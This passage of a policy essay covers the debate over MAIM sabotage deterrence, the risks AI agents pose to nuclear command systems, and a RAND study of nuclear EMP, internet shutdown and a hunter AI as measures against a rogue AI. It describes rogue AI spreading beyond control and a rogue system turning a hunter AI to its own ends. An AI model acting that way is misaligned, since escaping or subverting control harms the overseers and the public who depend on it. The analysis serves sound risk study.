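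Critics doubt that MAIM would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or a rival sabotages it, so the state may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and would have a reason to avoid the most threatening methods, particularly an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. This is a fair answer, but it mainly shows that sabotage could slow such a state down, which falls short of deterring it.

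Other objections concern when a state would strike. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no red line as obvious as a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal, in its present form, doesn't meet established conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't reliably observe each other's progress and that a sudden advance could surprise them.

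Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is itself a usable red line, and that threats can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But both sides can see a blackout, whereas AI systems could take over research inside a company without any visible sign. The comparison therefore does more to show that vague threats can deter than to answer Arnold.

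David Abecassis says a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that inspections could let states agree on earlier red lines if a recursion turned out to be faster.

The most relevant criticism of MAIM is that it could start the conflict it is meant to prevent. Rehman and colleagues worry that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this a danger of any race to superintelligence, and argue that agreed warnings, inspections and a known order of responses would reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that a race also raises the risk of war, but objects that deterrence works only if all the important players already believe in it, and there may always be one who doesn't. It also expects better chips and algorithms to make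 any such arrangement temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would last only some years, until states could replace it with something easier to verify.

Some analysts at RAND would rather reduce the need for threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Their strategy isn't meant to win the race or slow it down. A country that could survive a rival's advance would feel less pressure to attack first.

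The idea of physical strikes has nevertheless moved closer to ordinary policy debate. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, considers how Washington and Beijing might gain or lose power through AGI. According to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language article relaying *South China Morning Post* reporting, Jacob Stokes lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options in the report, including strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, also urged US agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. William Hartung, an arms analyst, said it would be extremely reckless to attack China's data centres over how it might use them in future, and warned of war between two nuclear powers.

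These threats also make it harder to defend against ordinary AI-driven attacks. Cooling systems fail by accident, as they did in Virginia and the Netherlands in 2026. If a rival had threatened to sabotage cooling, its intelligence services would be the first suspects after such a failure. A government that disabled one foreign server to stop a criminal's AI agent might appear to be starting a campaign against the other country's AI industry.

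MAIM could also discourage protection that data centres need against criminals. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Better locks and tested backups would help against thieves, but a rival might think they were meant to make sabotage impossible.

### Accidents involving nuclear forces

In the worst case, a response would interfere with nuclear command, control and communications systems, which detect attacks, carry warnings to leaders and send orders to missiles, submarines and bombers. These systems use many satellites and networks, some of which also serve ordinary military forces or include commercial software.

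Suppose one country disables a foreign communications network because it believes that hostile AI agents are using it. It doesn't know that the network also carries data from the other country's early-warning radars. Commanders there lose some of that data during a crisis, and they may conclude that somebody is blinding them before a first strike. A Russian missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so commanders on either side may have very little time to find out what has happened. They might fear losing their weapons unless they use them first.

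Old equipment gives some protection, because much of it has few connections for an intruder to use. Senior American commanders have told Congress that they consider the present cyber threat to these systems fairly small. However, a firewall flaw in the 1990s could have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic, and investigators found further weaknesses in the 2010s. Modernisation may increase the danger, since commanders want newer systems that share data more quickly with other forces.

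AI agents add to this risk mainly by making attacks on military networks cheaper and harder to predict. More attacks mean more chances to hit the wrong system, and an agent might reach a connected network its operator never meant to touch. Defensive agents pose the same problem if they pursue an attacker into foreign networks. Criminals are especially worrying because they may not know which systems are connected to nuclear forces, and a government under pressure could blame another state for their attacks.

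States could promise not to use agents against nuclear command systems, but they are unlikely to tell each other which commercial networks those systems depend on. A more practical rule would require a head of government's approval before anyone disables foreign military or communications networks, and advance warning to the other side whenever possible. Steps within a defender's own country carry far less of this risk, but an operator should still find out whether a data centre or network serves the armed forces before cutting it off.

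### Three global options

If an AI system had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider measures much broader than cutting power to a building. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that one country could in principle carry out quickly by itself: a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and a second AI designed to fight the first. According to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper concludes that none of them is a reliable solution.

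A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids. *How to kill a rogue AI* describes the Starfish Prime test of 1962, in which the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. The pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, nearly 900 miles away. But a pulse can reach only places within sight of the explosion. At a height of 250 miles, that is a circle about 1,370 miles in radius, or roughly 3% of the Earth's surface, so a single bomb couldn't stop an AI running on several continents.

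The damage from a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would be hard to predict. Long power lines pick up the pulse easily, while computers inside a shielded building might survive and continue on backup power. The defender could therefore cut power to hospitals and water systems without stopping the AI. Other nuclear powers would see a missile launch and a nuclear explosion, and might retaliate before they believed any explanation.

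Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it is probably impossible to do completely. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers withdrew these announcements, much of the internet would become unreachable. But no government controls all those carriers, and the remaining networks could find other routes. Cutting undersea cables, which carry about 97% of the world's internet traffic, wouldn't complete the shutdown either, because there are too many cables and too many alternatives to them. Even a complete shutdown would leave each copy of the AI running on its own machine. People would lose payments, deliveries and emergency communications, and the defenders would lose their means of coordinating.

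The third option is to send one AI to find and disable another. This might do less immediate damage, but the hunter would have to break into computers all over the world without their owners' permission, so it would itself be an autonomous cyber agent. Other defenders might mistake it for a second attacker and try to stop it. It would also need to be at least roughly as capable as its target, and its makers could lose control of it in the same way. According to Vermeer's analysis, as reported by 112.ua, the rogue AI could also turn the hunter to its own advantage. The defender would then have given the rogue AI a second set of tools and access to every machine the hunter had entered.
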